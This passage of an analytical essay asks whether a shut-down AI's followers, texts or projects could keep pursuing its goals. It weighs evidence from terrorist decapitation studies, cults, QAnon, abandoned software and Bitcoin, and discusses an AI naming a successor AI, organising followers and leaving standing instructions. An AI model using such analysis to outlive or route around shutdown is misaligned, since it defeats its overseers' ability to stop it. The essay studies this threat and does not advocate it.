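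Jordan's comparison of 53% with 70% is probably biased. A group that breaks up after eighteen months has had little time to lose a leader, so short-lived groups are overrepresented among those that never lost one, which makes keeping a leader look bad for survival. Price's method avoids this by comparing groups year by year. He also left out most groups with fewer than four attacks, which removes many that barely got started. In his sample, unlike Jordan's, even the raw counts show that groups that lost a leader had ended more often (93 of 131, or 71%) than the others (44 of 76, or 58%).

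Leaders of weak groups are also easier to capture or kill. Informers come forward when a group is losing, and governments tend to catch leaders at turning points in a war, so the group might have collapsed anyway. This would make losing a leader look more damaging than it is. Johnston tries to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, because luck often decides which succeed. In 1916, for example, agents working for the American army got into the camp of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his coffee. He drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Johnston checked whether successes and failures came in different circumstances, such as richer countries or more mountainous terrain, and found only one possible difference, in population.

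Natural deaths avoid a problem with studying killings, which is that a group already weakening may be easier to attack. Price found that groups whose leader died of illness or in an accident were 2.5 times as likely to end as other groups, although the estimate rests on few cases and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of these groups ended in the year their leader died. Such deaths are probably the closest match to an AI's shutdown, since nobody need be hunting the AI's followers at the time.

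The rank of the leader removed also matters. Jordan's 298 cases include deputies, whereas Price and Johnston counted only top leaders. Jordan later assembled 1,276 cases for a book. According to NDU Press (2023), she found that removing the top leadership reduced a group's activity more than removing the layer below, which brings her findings closer to Price's and Johnston's.

Rigterink's result is harder to reconcile with Johnston's, since he found fewer attacks after a successful removal once he allowed for the region and the method used. She studied one country, and only the year or so after each strike. But her explanation matters more here than the number of attacks. According to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, the increase was steeper in more centralised groups and came with infighting and splits, and the attacks suggested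 that the preferences of lower-ranking members were taking over. If so, the groups became more active while following the leader's strategy less, and counting attacks would overstate how far they were still pursuing the leader's goals.

The studies suggest that losing a leader makes a group more likely to end, especially if it is young, but that most groups still exist two years later. An originator's organisation may therefore outlast the originator, but the studies don't show whether it would keep pursuing the originator's goal, because none of them measured whether the surviving groups were still trying to achieve what their leaders had wanted.

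### Did al-Qaeda's violence still need its centre?

In 2008 two terrorism researchers disagreed about whether the main threat still came from Osama bin Laden's organisation, al-Qaeda. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in *Leaderless Jihad* that it now came from small groups of friends in Western cities who radicalised one another, found encouragement online and attacked without being recruited or commanded. Bruce Hoffman responded in *Foreign Affairs* with a review called *The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism*. He argued that al-Qaeda's leaders had regrouped in the Pakistani borderlands and were training people and planning attacks again. Some plots that had at first looked home-grown, such as the London bombings of 2005, turned out to have links to those leaders.

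In an earlier essay, reprinted in *The Symmetries and Redundancies of Terror* (2007), Hoffman predicted that killing bin Laden would not end the threat. He compared bin Laden to the chief executive of a multinational company with many capable managers and some sort of succession plan. *A New Framework for Network Disruption* (2011) quotes his view that the United States had to both destroy al-Qaeda's leadership and disrupt the appeal of its message. He and Sageman disagreed about whether the message could sustain the threat without the leadership.

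American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011 and took a large collection of documents from his house. Price reads them as evidence against the leaderless theory, because they showed that bin Laden was still deeply involved in planning attacks. Hoffman was right at least that the central leadership was still trying to direct the movement.

It is less clear whether anyone followed its directions. *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024) uses letters from the same house to study how al-Qaeda responded to drones. It argues that leaders can find ways to avoid surveillance, but lower-level operatives resist the inconvenience, and the leaders of a decentralised group with little money have trouble making them comply. In terms of the four jobs, al-Qaeda's centre could notice a change but struggled to get the rest of the group to act on it. In a review of Jordan's book,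 the military affairs website War on the Rocks adds that bin Laden's death had little effect on al-Qaeda's affiliates in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara.

Whether a violent group can carry on without its leader depends on the kind of violence. Friends who share a grievance can attack with a van or a knife without instructions if they have a story about why it is worth doing, much as QAnon's followers later kept going without orders. Sending trained teams against several airliners at once requires someone to arrange the money, training and timing. The same distinction would apply to an AI's followers, who could pursue some goals separately but would need someone to coordinate a large, well-timed effort.

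### When a scientist or a founder dies

Armed groups are an odd model for a chatbot's followers, so two studies of peaceful deaths are a useful check on the evidence from those groups. Both studies use deaths early enough to be more or less unexpected.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published less in those fields. People who had never worked with them published 8.6% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

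This is good for the subject but not for the dead scientist's own programme, since the field grew in directions that others chose. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. After the death, they were more likely to stay away if the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or had a say over grants and journals. These allies could defend the star's approach for a while by controlling who entered the field, rather than by producing more of the star's kind of work.

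In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied what happened to young Norwegian firms after the deaths of more than 500 founders. Sales at these firms were on average about 60% lower than at similar firms whose founder lived, and employment was about 17% lower. Two years after the death, the firms were also about 20% less likely to have survived, and after four years the survivors showed no sign of catching up.

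These companies had contracts, accounts, salaried staff and a legal form designed to outlive its owners. If even they lost more than half their sales, a loose group of volunteers would probably do no better. On the other hand, the founder of a small company often does all the selling, and customers may leave because the person they trusted has gone. A group whose AI did all of its outside work would suffer a similar loss.

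### From a person to an office

The sociologist Max Weber described how some groups survive the loss of their leader. He called authority charismatic when people obey a leader because they believe the leader has extraordinary gifts. Such authority is unstable even while the leader is alive, because the leader must keep proving those gifts, and it has no obvious heir. Followers usually want the arrangement to last, especially the leader's assistants, whose positions and often livelihoods depend on it. So they turn it into a more ordinary form of authority, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

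A group that loses its leader has to find a successor. Members can search for a person who bears certain signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for the Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The leader can name an heir, the leader's assistants can choose one, or the position can pass down a family. The group depends least on any one person when people come to believe that the leader's special gift belongs to the office, so that a priest's sacraments count because he was ordained, whether or not he is holy. Meanwhile, regular dues replace occasional donations, and written rules replace the leader's judgment of each case.

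A mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, in 1844, when the church was fourteen years old. Several men claimed to be his successor. Most members followed Brigham Young, who headed the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, a governing body that Smith had set up. The church later adopted the rule that the longest-serving apostle takes over. It now has more than 17 million members.

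The Order of the Solar Temple had no such offices. Price cites its teaching, a mix of the Knights Templar, Egyptian ideas about death, folk medicine and ecological catastrophe, as so complicated that members needed their leaders to interpret it. He writes that the group ceased to exist after its leader's suicide. That happened in October 1994, when the two men who ran it and 51 others died in murders and suicides in Switzerland and Canada. A few members still held the belief strongly enough to act on it after the organisation had gone, and another 21 people connected with the group died in further murders and suicides in 1995 and 1997.

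The contrast between the two fits Weber's account, but it is a weak test because many of the Solar Temple's members died with its leaders. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, is perhaps a fairer case of a movement with no workable way to replace its leader. It changed its name to Aleph after its leader was arrested, and according to Price its membership fell by more than 90% during the 1990s.

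Routinisation also changes what a movement does. Smith had taught his inner circle that men should take several wives. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the church announced it was giving up the practice, and groups that refused eventually broke away. The church had adapted and kept going, while the small breakaway groups stayed closer to Smith's teaching on this point. Which was more faithful to him depends on whether his goal was a particular way of life or a church that would last.

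### Surviving with a new aim

The March of Dimes shows that an organisation can entirely outlive its original goal. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to what doctors took to be polio, founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Volunteers collected small change for research and patient care. Roosevelt died in 1945, and for the next ten years the foundation did what he had set it up to do. It paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and organised an enormous field trial, and in April 1955 the researchers announced that the vaccine worked.

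Those ten years are a very good example of a group pursuing a goal without the person who set it. The foundation raised money, chose between lines of research and changed its plans as results came in, all to achieve the goal Roosevelt had given it. His former law partner, Basil O'Connor, ran it throughout, so a trusted deputy had taken over the coordinator's jobs.

When polio was about to disappear, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis still had many experienced volunteers. The sociologist David Sills studied them for *The Volunteers* (1957) and found that many already saw the foundation as more than a polio charity and expected it to take up another cause. He called such a change a succession of goals. In 1958 the foundation chose birth defects, and it still works on the health of mothers and babies.

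Roosevelt's goal had been reached, so nobody betrayed him. But the episode shows what the capacity List and Pettit describe can lead to. A group that can revise its plans when the facts change can usually revise its aims by the same procedure. If a group is too rigid to do this, it keeps following the founder's words but may soon stop serving the founder's purpose. An originator who wants followers to be both adaptable and faithful has to hope that they will treat some questions as settled and all others as open, long after anyone can tell them which are which.

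### What an AI's followers would have

Age is the most consistent predictor of survival in the studies of armed groups, although Johnston found signs that removing a leader did more damage in older campaigns. A following gathered around an AI would be a few years old at most. Jordan found that groups under ten years old were the easiest to break up, and in Price's model, losing a leader raises their risk of ending more than it does for older groups.

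Age is probably a proxy for things that groups build over time, though, and a young group can build them early. In the spring of 2010, American and Iraqi forces killed the two leaders of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. A *New York Times* article, mentioned in University of Chicago Magazine, applied Jordan's findings and suggested that the killings might work because the branch was only seven years old and shrinking. Four years later its successor, the Islamic State, captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. Jordan pointed out in 2012 that the branch's documents showed it had already developed a bureaucracy, despite the danger of putting so much on paper.

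Bureaucracy is one of the two sources of resilience in Jordan's theory, and the one an AI could more easily supply. The AI could write the rules, keep the membership list and record why the group made each decision. Leaders of secret groups often avoid bureaucracy because they fear infiltrators and rivals. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to command in his absence, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power. Capable deputies would be less of a threat to an AI that worked in the open.

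But a group can have a file of rules without being used to following them. The more useful the AI is, the less practice anyone else will have at these jobs. If it draws up the rota, answers newcomers' questions and settles every quarrel within a second, its followers have no reason to learn how. The firms in Norway suggest what happens when the person who did most of the work disappears.

Jordan's other source of resilience is popular support, which an AI's followers would usually have little of. In 2004 Israel killed two leaders of Hamas within weeks of each other, and two years later Hamas won the Palestinian elections. The Combating Terrorism Center article attributes Hamas's resilience partly to the schools, religious institutions and social services that tied it to the people around it. People who met an AI separately online would not share a neighbourhood, and would have no one nearby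 in the habit of sheltering or funding them. They could look for allies, which would help, since Price found that armed groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end than groups without. Otherwise they would have to join an existing movement, which would have its own aims.

Leaders can easily name a successor, but it is hard to get followers to accept one. Ayman al-Zawahiri had been bin Laden's deputy for years, yet al-Qaeda took about six weeks after bin Laden's death to announce him as leader, and observers doubted that he had enough charisma. An AI could name a trusted follower, who would face the same difficulty, or a second AI system that already had access to the accounts and records. The second AI could start coordinating the group the same day, but followers would still have to decide whether to listen to it, and whoever shut down the first system would have an obvious reason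 to shut down the second.

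## How stories and published work guide people who never meet

Followers with no organisation or successor to guide them can still act together if they have read the same text. The text may be a story, from which each reader learns what is wrong, who should act and what to do next. If enough people have read that a paint company is poisoning their river and that customers have to stop it, they can boycott the company without ever speaking to one another.

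A shared work can also guide people who never meet. People who open a half-finished encyclopedia article can see which dates are missing and fill them in without being assigned the job. Biologists call this *stigmergy*. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the idea in 1959 to explain how termites build. A termite drops a pellet of soil, which prompts other termites to drop theirs in the same place, and together they build a pillar without any of them having a plan for it.

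*Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) gives the general principle that work leaves a trace in the environment, which stimulates further work by the same agent or another. Tasks can then happen in the right order without planning, control or direct contact. Heylighen's companion paper, *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, applies this to ants' scent trails and to people who edit Wikipedia. The AI Village agents who shared one file worked partly this way, because they could see in the file what the others had already done. Litter in a park is a similar trace, which may be why Alice in Philadelphia needed so little instruction.

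An author who relies on text can fail in three ways. The text may disappear, it may survive without anyone using it, or people may use it for something the author never wanted. A text can avoid one of these problems and still have another.

### How long text stays available

In *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center report, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) checked nearly a million web pages that a crawler had found between 2013 and 2023 to see which still existed in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of the pages from 2013, 22% of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023.

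After ten years, 62% of the 2013 pages were left. Fewer than one in five would have been left if pages had kept disappearing as fast as the newest ones did. So pages seem to disappear quickly at first and then slowly, as the effects of persuasion do, although this compares different pages from different years. The later loss is much slower for pages than for opinions, and most web pages outlast the change of mind that an AI produces in a single conversation.

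Posts on social media are more fragile. Chapekis and colleagues followed almost 5 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and by mid-June 18% were no longer visible. Half of those disappeared within six days. In 60% of cases, the owner had deleted the account or made it private, or Twitter had suspended it. Tweets from new accounts and from accounts with the default picture were especially likely to disappear. An AI that had posted through a few hundred hastily created accounts could therefore lose much of its published work along with the accounts.

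Many dead web pages survive as archived copies. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, a library of saved web pages, rechecked Pew's data in *Gone but Not Forgotten*. The archive held copies of more than half of the dead pages, which reduced the share that had vanished completely from about one in four to one in ten. Part of this success was accidental, because the Wayback Machine had taken in recent data from the same crawler that Pew used. It had saved only about 38% of the dead pages from 2013. Readers also need a dead page's address to look for it in an archive, so a saved page may still have lost most of its audience.

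People who dislike a text preserve it too, as Shambaugh did when he asked GitHub to keep MJ Rathbun's account online. Admirers preserve a chatbot's prompts and manifestos by reposting them. Whoever shuts down an AI can usually delete what is on their own machines, but not what other people have copied.

### What retelling does to a message

Many people know a text only through what others tell them about it. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how a story changes as people retell it. He had British participants read a Native American story and retell it from memory, and in some of his experiments each person worked from the previous person's version. The story gradually changed to fit what the participants found familiar. For example, canoes became boats, and the ghosts in the story's title tended to drop out.

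Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran a modern version with 15 chains of about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical in some soaps and toothpastes, then discussed it with a second person. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

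Most of the information disappeared quickly. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 points, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People in the chain also added seven points of their own, two of which survived to the end. The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations, 53% of the points that came up in one chain were missing from another, and by the tenth this had risen to 87%. People in one chain ended up talking about Greenpeace protests, and people in another about breastfeeding.

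The overall attitude travelled much better than the facts. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the tenth conversation contained about 11% as many reassuring sentences as the first, but 24% as many alarming ones. Speakers tended to pass on whatever suited their own view. Those who thought such chemicals dangerous dropped more of the reassuring points, and those who were less worried tended to do the opposite, although this correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved towards the message they heard. In the researchers' model, with 0 for perfectly safe and 1 for extremely dangerous,

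new view = old view + 0.45 × (tone of the message − old view)

Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message with a tone of 0.8 moves to 0.58, then slants the next conversation to match. When the researchers simulated long chains of like-minded people, the message changed until it matched what the people had originally thought, even if it had started out supporting the opposite view.

A message shifts towards the opinions of whoever passes it on, and its author has less influence on the result with each retelling. Whether this is a problem depends on what the author wanted. If MJ Rathbun's aim had been to make programmers vaguely hostile to matplotlib's maintainers, a garbled rumour would have been enough, at least among people who already resented them. But getting a particular change into the code requires details, which are lost first as the message spreads.

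Language models also alter what they pass on. In *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories and found that it favoured much the same things people do, such as threats and details that fit gender stereotypes. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), by Perez, Kovač and colleagues, found that texts drifted more when the models had looser instructions. A story that reaches readers through chatbot summaries can therefore change before any human retells it.

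Unlike people in a chain of conversations, readers of a published text can go back to the original, but this may help less than one would hope. In a later chain experiment on subjects such as nuclear power and food additives, seeing the original information again did not reduce people's bias.

### QAnon after Q

QAnon offers a rare chance to see what a large following does when the author of its story stops writing. It began in 2017, when an anonymous poster called Q claimed to have inside knowledge of a secret war that Donald Trump was waging against Satan-worshipping pedophiles in the American elite. Followers learned from the story who their enemy was and that Trump would win. Their part was to decipher Q's short, cryptic posts, spread the word and wait for "the storm", a day of reckoning for the elite. Q stopped posting in December 2020, a month after Trump lost the presidential election.

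Belief in QAnon persisted. The polling organisation PRRI first asked about it in March 2021, and its *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* compares that survey with one from a year later. PRRI repeated the questions before the 2024 election.

| Survey | Believers | Doubters | Rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| March 2022 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| 2024 | 19% | 49% | 32% |

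The first two surveys are more useful here because somebody using Q's old account began posting again in June 2022. PRRI did not ask these questions before Q stopped posting, so its figures cannot show whether the silence initially reduced support for the movement. They do show that support was not falling a year later.

It is less certain that the surveys measure Q's influence. PRRI asked people whether they agreed with three statements: that Satan-worshipping pedophiles control the government, media and finance, that a storm will soon sweep away the elites, and that patriots may have to resort to violence. PRRI's *The Persistence of QAnon in the Post-Trump Era* (2022) reports that 5% of Americans completely agreed with the first statement and another 11% mostly agreed. None of the statements mentions Q, and some of the people who agreed may never have read Q's posts.

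Other people also kept telling the story. America (2021) reported that people who trusted far-right news outlets most were 8.8 times as likely to be QAnon believers as people who most trusted the main broadcast networks. Quin Monson, a political scientist interviewed by The Salt Lake Tribune (2022), thinks belief in QAnon comes mostly from conservative Republicans' use of such media. The surveys cannot rule out that believers choose outlets that agree with them. Many broadcasters and promoters were available to take over from Q, so QAnon shows what can happen without the originator but not without any coordinator.

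With no new posts to interpret, believers had to decide for themselves what came next, and they disagreed. Some joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others expected Trump to return to office that March. In November 2021 hundreds gathered in Dallas at the site of President John F. Kennedy's assassination, because they thought his son, who had died in 1999, was about to reappear. Nobody had the authority to tell the crowd that it had misunderstood. Ron Watkins, who used to run the website where Q posted, stood for Congress in Arizona and lost.

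In 2024, among registered voters whom PRRI counted as believers, 80% said they would vote for Trump, but 19% preferred Kamala Harris. Trump is the hero of Q's story, so it's hard to see how anyone could accept it as Q told it and then vote against him. Perhaps these people had kept the suspicion of elites and dropped the rest, much as people in the triclosan chains passed on the alarm without the facts. Or perhaps they had never followed Q and merely distrusted the government. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

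QAnon followers faced a harder test in July 2025, when Trump, by then president again, dismissed demands that he release all the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They had expected him to expose this sort of crime. Religion News Service reports that some felt betrayed while others looked for a new interpretation. In Media Matters' *QAnon world roiled by Trump opposing releasing the Epstein files*, a promoter called "Melissa Redpill" argues that Trump was stirring up the controversy to attract more attention.

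Her response did adjust to events, but it protected the story. Someone pursuing the story's stated goal, to expose the abusers, would have looked for another way to get the files. The followers who felt betrayed and kept demanding the files were more faithful to that goal, though they were also in conflict with the story's hero. Nobody knows what Q really wanted, so nobody can say whether either group was serving Q's own goal.

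### Software whose main developers left

Computer code leaves less room for interpretation. When a program crashes, its users can see that something needs fixing, and if the code is open source, any of them may fix it.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. They defined each project's main developers as the smallest group who were the chief contributors to at least half its files. Programmers call the size of this group the "truck factor", meaning the number of people a truck would have to hit before the project was in serious trouble. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects.

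In 315 projects, all the main developers left at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new main developer emerged. In 86% of the surviving projects, there was only one. At satis, a tool for PHP programmers, one of the two main developers stopped in August 2015 and the other in December. By January 2017 somebody new had done enough work to count as a main developer, and the project was active again.

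The median project among the other 187 still received 126 changes after its main developers left, from people who made small contributions but did not take charge of the whole project. Replacements for the main developers also became less likely with time. Of those that did appear, 64% came in the first year and 23% in the second.

When the researchers asked the new main developers why they had stepped in, 33 replied. The most common reason, given by 17, was that they used the software themselves. One had been struggling with bugs in his own products and decided to fix them for everybody. Eleven wanted to contribute to open source. Only five mentioned keeping the project from dying, and loyalty to the original developer was not a common answer.

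This helps an author who wanted to write useful software, because the users want the same thing. An author with some other purpose could not count on the users, who would repair the parts they needed and might well remove whatever served only the author.

Seeing what was missing did not always enable the new developers to add it. Five had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the people who could grant it had disappeared. Anyone may start a separate copy, but users then have to find out about it and switch. Twelve of the new developers said that friendly, active owners or members had helped them, so some of what looks like coordination through code was ordinary contact between people.

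Surviving projects had a median age of three years when they lost their main developers, compared with four for the others. Price found the opposite pattern in armed groups, where losing a leader endangered younger groups more. Avelino and colleagues guess that the older projects were either mostly finished or had failed to attract anyone new. A young program probably still has obvious gaps for a newcomer to fill.

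The 41% is probably too high for software in general, because the researchers chose the most popular projects, which have more users to draw on, and excluded any openly labelled as unmaintained. But they may also have counted some long breaks as departures. They treated developers as gone after a year without changing the code, and by their own check about 18% of main developers had at some point paused for at least that long and come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites an earlier study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers stopped contributing for a year or more.

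### Why Bitcoin outlived Satoshi Nakamoto

Volunteers rescue a program if enough of them happen to need it. Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank, has a more dependable source of labour because it pays the people who keep it running. Its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and has never been reliably identified, published the design in 2008 and started the network in January 2009. Nakamoto stopped posting in public at the end of 2010 and told a fellow developer in April 2011 that he had moved on to other things, but the network is still running.

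Bitcoin depends on people called miners, whose computers collect recent payments into a "block" and compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the block to the public record and receives new bitcoins, plus fees from the people making the payments. The reward of new bitcoins started at 50 per block and halves about every four years, most recently to 3.125 in 2024. Thousands of computers hold copies of the record, so it is much less likely to disappear than an ordinary web page.

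The software also adjusts to the number of miners. It aims for one block every ten minutes, which makes 2,016 blocks in two weeks, and after every 2,016 blocks it resets the difficulty of the puzzle:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time the last 2,016 blocks took)

If miners leave, blocks take longer and the puzzle becomes easier, so mining pays better for those who remain. In 2021 China shut down its miners, who made up a large share of the world's total. Blocks slowed, the difficulty fell by about 28% in a single step that July, and mining recovered as machines started up in other countries. This comes close to passing Flint's test, since the system returned to its target after a government severely disrupted it, without any of the miners having to care what Nakamoto wanted.

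But people had to step in when the rules were in question. In March 2013 a new version of the software accidentally split the network, with some computers accepting a block that others rejected. Developers noticed, agreed in an online chat which branch to keep, and persuaded large groups of miners to go back to the older version.

A deeper dispute was over the size of the blocks. In 2010 Nakamoto had limited each one to a megabyte, and by 2015 they were filling up. One side wanted bigger blocks so that small payments would stay cheap. The other feared that bigger blocks would make the record too large for ordinary people to store and check, leaving that job to a few companies. Both sides could find support in Nakamoto's old posts, and each could claim to be the true successor, as the rival heirs of Joseph Smith had. In August 2017 the supporters of bigger blocks split off to start their own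 currency, Bitcoin Cash.

Nakamoto's paper described a way for people to pay each other online without going through a financial institution. Some people use Bitcoin that way, but many others hold it as an investment, often through a fund that pays a company to look after the coins, which brings a financial institution back in. The network has followed nearly all of Nakamoto's rules for more than fifteen years, but it has served his stated purpose less well.

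### Activity that rewards its participants

Bitcoin mining belongs to a wider class of processes that have a robust tendency to play out no matter which agents carry out which steps. Critch (2021) describes this class in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others continue and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

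Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and commented on it as tkgilbert, emphasises roles. A market's behaviour, for instance, is often easier to understand by looking at buyers, sellers and regulators than at the decisions of any particular firm.

Critch suggests that a robust process of this kind probably has a control loop that keeps it on course. Bitcoin's difficulty rule is one such loop, and competition is the loop in his stories about AI. Companies hand their management over to software to keep up with competitors that do the same, and the automated companies trade more and more with one another until people can no longer control them. Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, but the ending is the same. In one version, governments cannot stop the process without a civil war against the companies and the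 people who depend on them. Critch therefore thinks that shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough to stop such a process.

These scenarios are invented, and other researchers disputed them in the discussion that followed. One objection was that competition may explain why companies keep producing but not what happens to the proceeds. If each company really served its owners, it could compete just as hard and still spend its profits on what they wanted. Critch replied that companies can fail to agree to slow down even when each follows its board's instructions.

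The objection partly applies to an AI's dispersed influence too. An AI could set up an activity that pays its participants, which would give them a reason to continue after the shutdown. But they would do whatever paid, as the traders in the RATHBUN coin did, and the AI could no longer change what they were being paid for. Goal fidelity would stay high only if nobody could earn the payment without advancing the goal, and even Nakamoto only partly achieved that.

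Stopping such an activity is different from stopping whoever started it. Critch points out that keeping one person away from the restaurant can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else. Arresting Nakamoto in 2012 would have done very little to Bitcoin. A long fall in its price would do more, because miners have to pay for electricity. The difficulty rule can make the puzzle easier, but it has no control over what the coins are worth.

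## How far plans and standing instructions reach

Bitcoin miners don't need anyone to direct them because the network pays them. If nobody earns money by pursuing an AI's goal, the AI could instead leave people a *standing instruction*, a direction meant to hold until somebody withdraws it or its condition is met.

Such an instruction can specify the steps, such as going to a given address at ten on Saturday, filling the bags and leaving them by the east gate. Or it can state the aim, such as getting Devoe Park clean by the end of the month, and leave the steps to whoever carries it out. The AI Village's files gave the wrong park's address, so a volunteer who had only the steps would have cleaned the wrong park without noticing the mistake.

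A fixed plan fails at the first surprise because it gives the steps without their purposes. A volunteer who finds the east gate locked can't tell whether to use another gate, come back on Sunday or give up. But almost anyone can carry one out. A courier can deliver a letter on a given date without knowing what it says, or while disapproving of it.

Whoever carries out a stated aim must understand it well enough to recognise success. They must also accept it, because someone free to choose the steps can choose ones that serve a different end. For example, a volunteer given $500 to "improve the park" might buy litter bins, or might build the dog run he has wanted for years.

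### The odds of finishing a plan

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each has a 95% chance of going as expected, and a single surprise is enough to stop it. The chance of finishing is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Now suppose the people on the spot can repair 80% of surprises. A step then fails only when there is a surprise that they can't repair, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance of finishing becomes

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8)^20 = 0.99^20 ≈ 82%

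Without repairs, the plan has an even chance of getting through 13 or 14 steps. With them, it has an even chance of getting through 69. Repairs matter even more when surprises are common:

| Chance that a step goes as expected | Chance of finishing without repairs | Chance of finishing if people repair 80% of surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% |
| 90% | 12% | 67% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% |

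The calculation assumes that every step is necessary and that trouble at one step doesn't change the chance of trouble at the next. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in the same way for US federal programmes, which need a series of approvals. They found a paradox, since hardly any programme should succeed by this calculation, yet some do. Alexander (2008) re-examined their model in *Improbable Implementation*, after Bowen had dropped the assumption that the steps are independent. Success looks much more likely without that assumption, since one agency's approval can make the next agency more likely to approve, and an applicant who is refused can try again.

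Dependence between steps can also hurt the plan. Shutting down an AI might make every remaining step harder, because the suppliers, officials and volunteers it dealt with would no longer get replies. That would move the plan down several rows of the table.

The 82% also assumes that repairs leave the aim unchanged. If a quarter of them shift it, the chance of finishing with the original aim intact is

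(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.75)^20 = 0.98^20 ≈ 67%

The plan still finishes 82% of the time, but in about 15% of cases, people complete something the originator didn't ask for. An observer who counted only finished plans would miss this.

### What armies know about passing on intent

Armies have long thought about this problem because officers in battle can lose contact with their superiors, or the superiors can be killed. After its defeats by Napoleon, the Prussian army developed what Germans call *Auftragstaktik*, in which a commander assigns a mission and lets subordinates decide how to accomplish it. The US Army adopted a version called commander's intent, which first appeared in its main operations manual in 1982. By the 1993 edition, this was a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wanted at the end. Officers two levels down had to understand it, and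 it was meant to guide them even when the plan no longer applied.

The American manual dealt mainly with what to write. It left out the personal knowledge of subordinates that German commanders relied on, and the army-wide custom of backing anyone who used their judgment in good faith.

Officers often write the commander's intent badly. In one collection of 97 intent statements, the length ranged from 21 to 484 words. A brigade commander at a training centre in California was proud of a long statement that consisted mostly of orders to particular units. When a battalion commander asked him what he wanted, he gave a much clearer answer in a couple of sentences. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer describes company commanders who gave lengthy guidance under that heading during exercises. Dotterer thinks this confused aim with method and led to poor results, but this is an experienced observer's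 impression, without figures.

An experiment with four US Army battalions tested whether subordinates would act as their commander intended when events didn't go to plan. Each battalion commander wrote an order for an imaginary battle, including a statement of intent, and four of his company commanders spent a week turning it into their own orders. The company commanders then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, the enemy had made a company's task impossible, although the battalion could still reach its objective. In the other, the company had finished its task early and had to decide what to do next. The company commanders said what they would do, and their battalion commander judged whether each response was what he would have wanted.

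The battalion commander approved 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53%. Three of these matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three were quite different from what the battalion commander had proposed himself, but he liked the reasoning. That leaves 11 real matches, or 34%. With so few decisions, either percentage could be off by about 17 points. The company commanders had served under the same superior for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but those who had served longer did no better.

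Those who succeeded tended to go back to the statement of intent and to say they would coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The others mostly ignored the statement. Some waited for more information, and some stuck to their task although events elsewhere had made it pointless. In a few cases, the two officers meant different things by a standard term such as "delay".

If people handle surprises as the originator would have wanted only 34% to 53% of the time, the 20-step plan has a 51% to 62% chance of finishing as intended. That is higher than 36%, so stating the aim helps, but it is well below 82%. The officers also had advantages that an AI's followers would lack, such as the same training, the same manuals and a superior they had met.

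Too much freedom also causes problems. In Israel's 1956 campaign in Sinai, General Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a target and a route, told them to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours, and largely left them alone. At one point, a whole brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective, because nobody was coordinating the three, even though they all knew the aim.

### Trafalgar after Nelson fell

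In October 1805 Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson was waiting off Cadiz, in southern Spain, for a French and Spanish fleet to leave port. Fleets usually fought in two parallel lines, which took a long time to form and often produced no clear winner. In his secret memorandum of 9 October, printed in *Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*, Nelson planned instead to attack in columns, cut through the enemy's line, and overpower its centre and rear before the ships in front could turn back to help.

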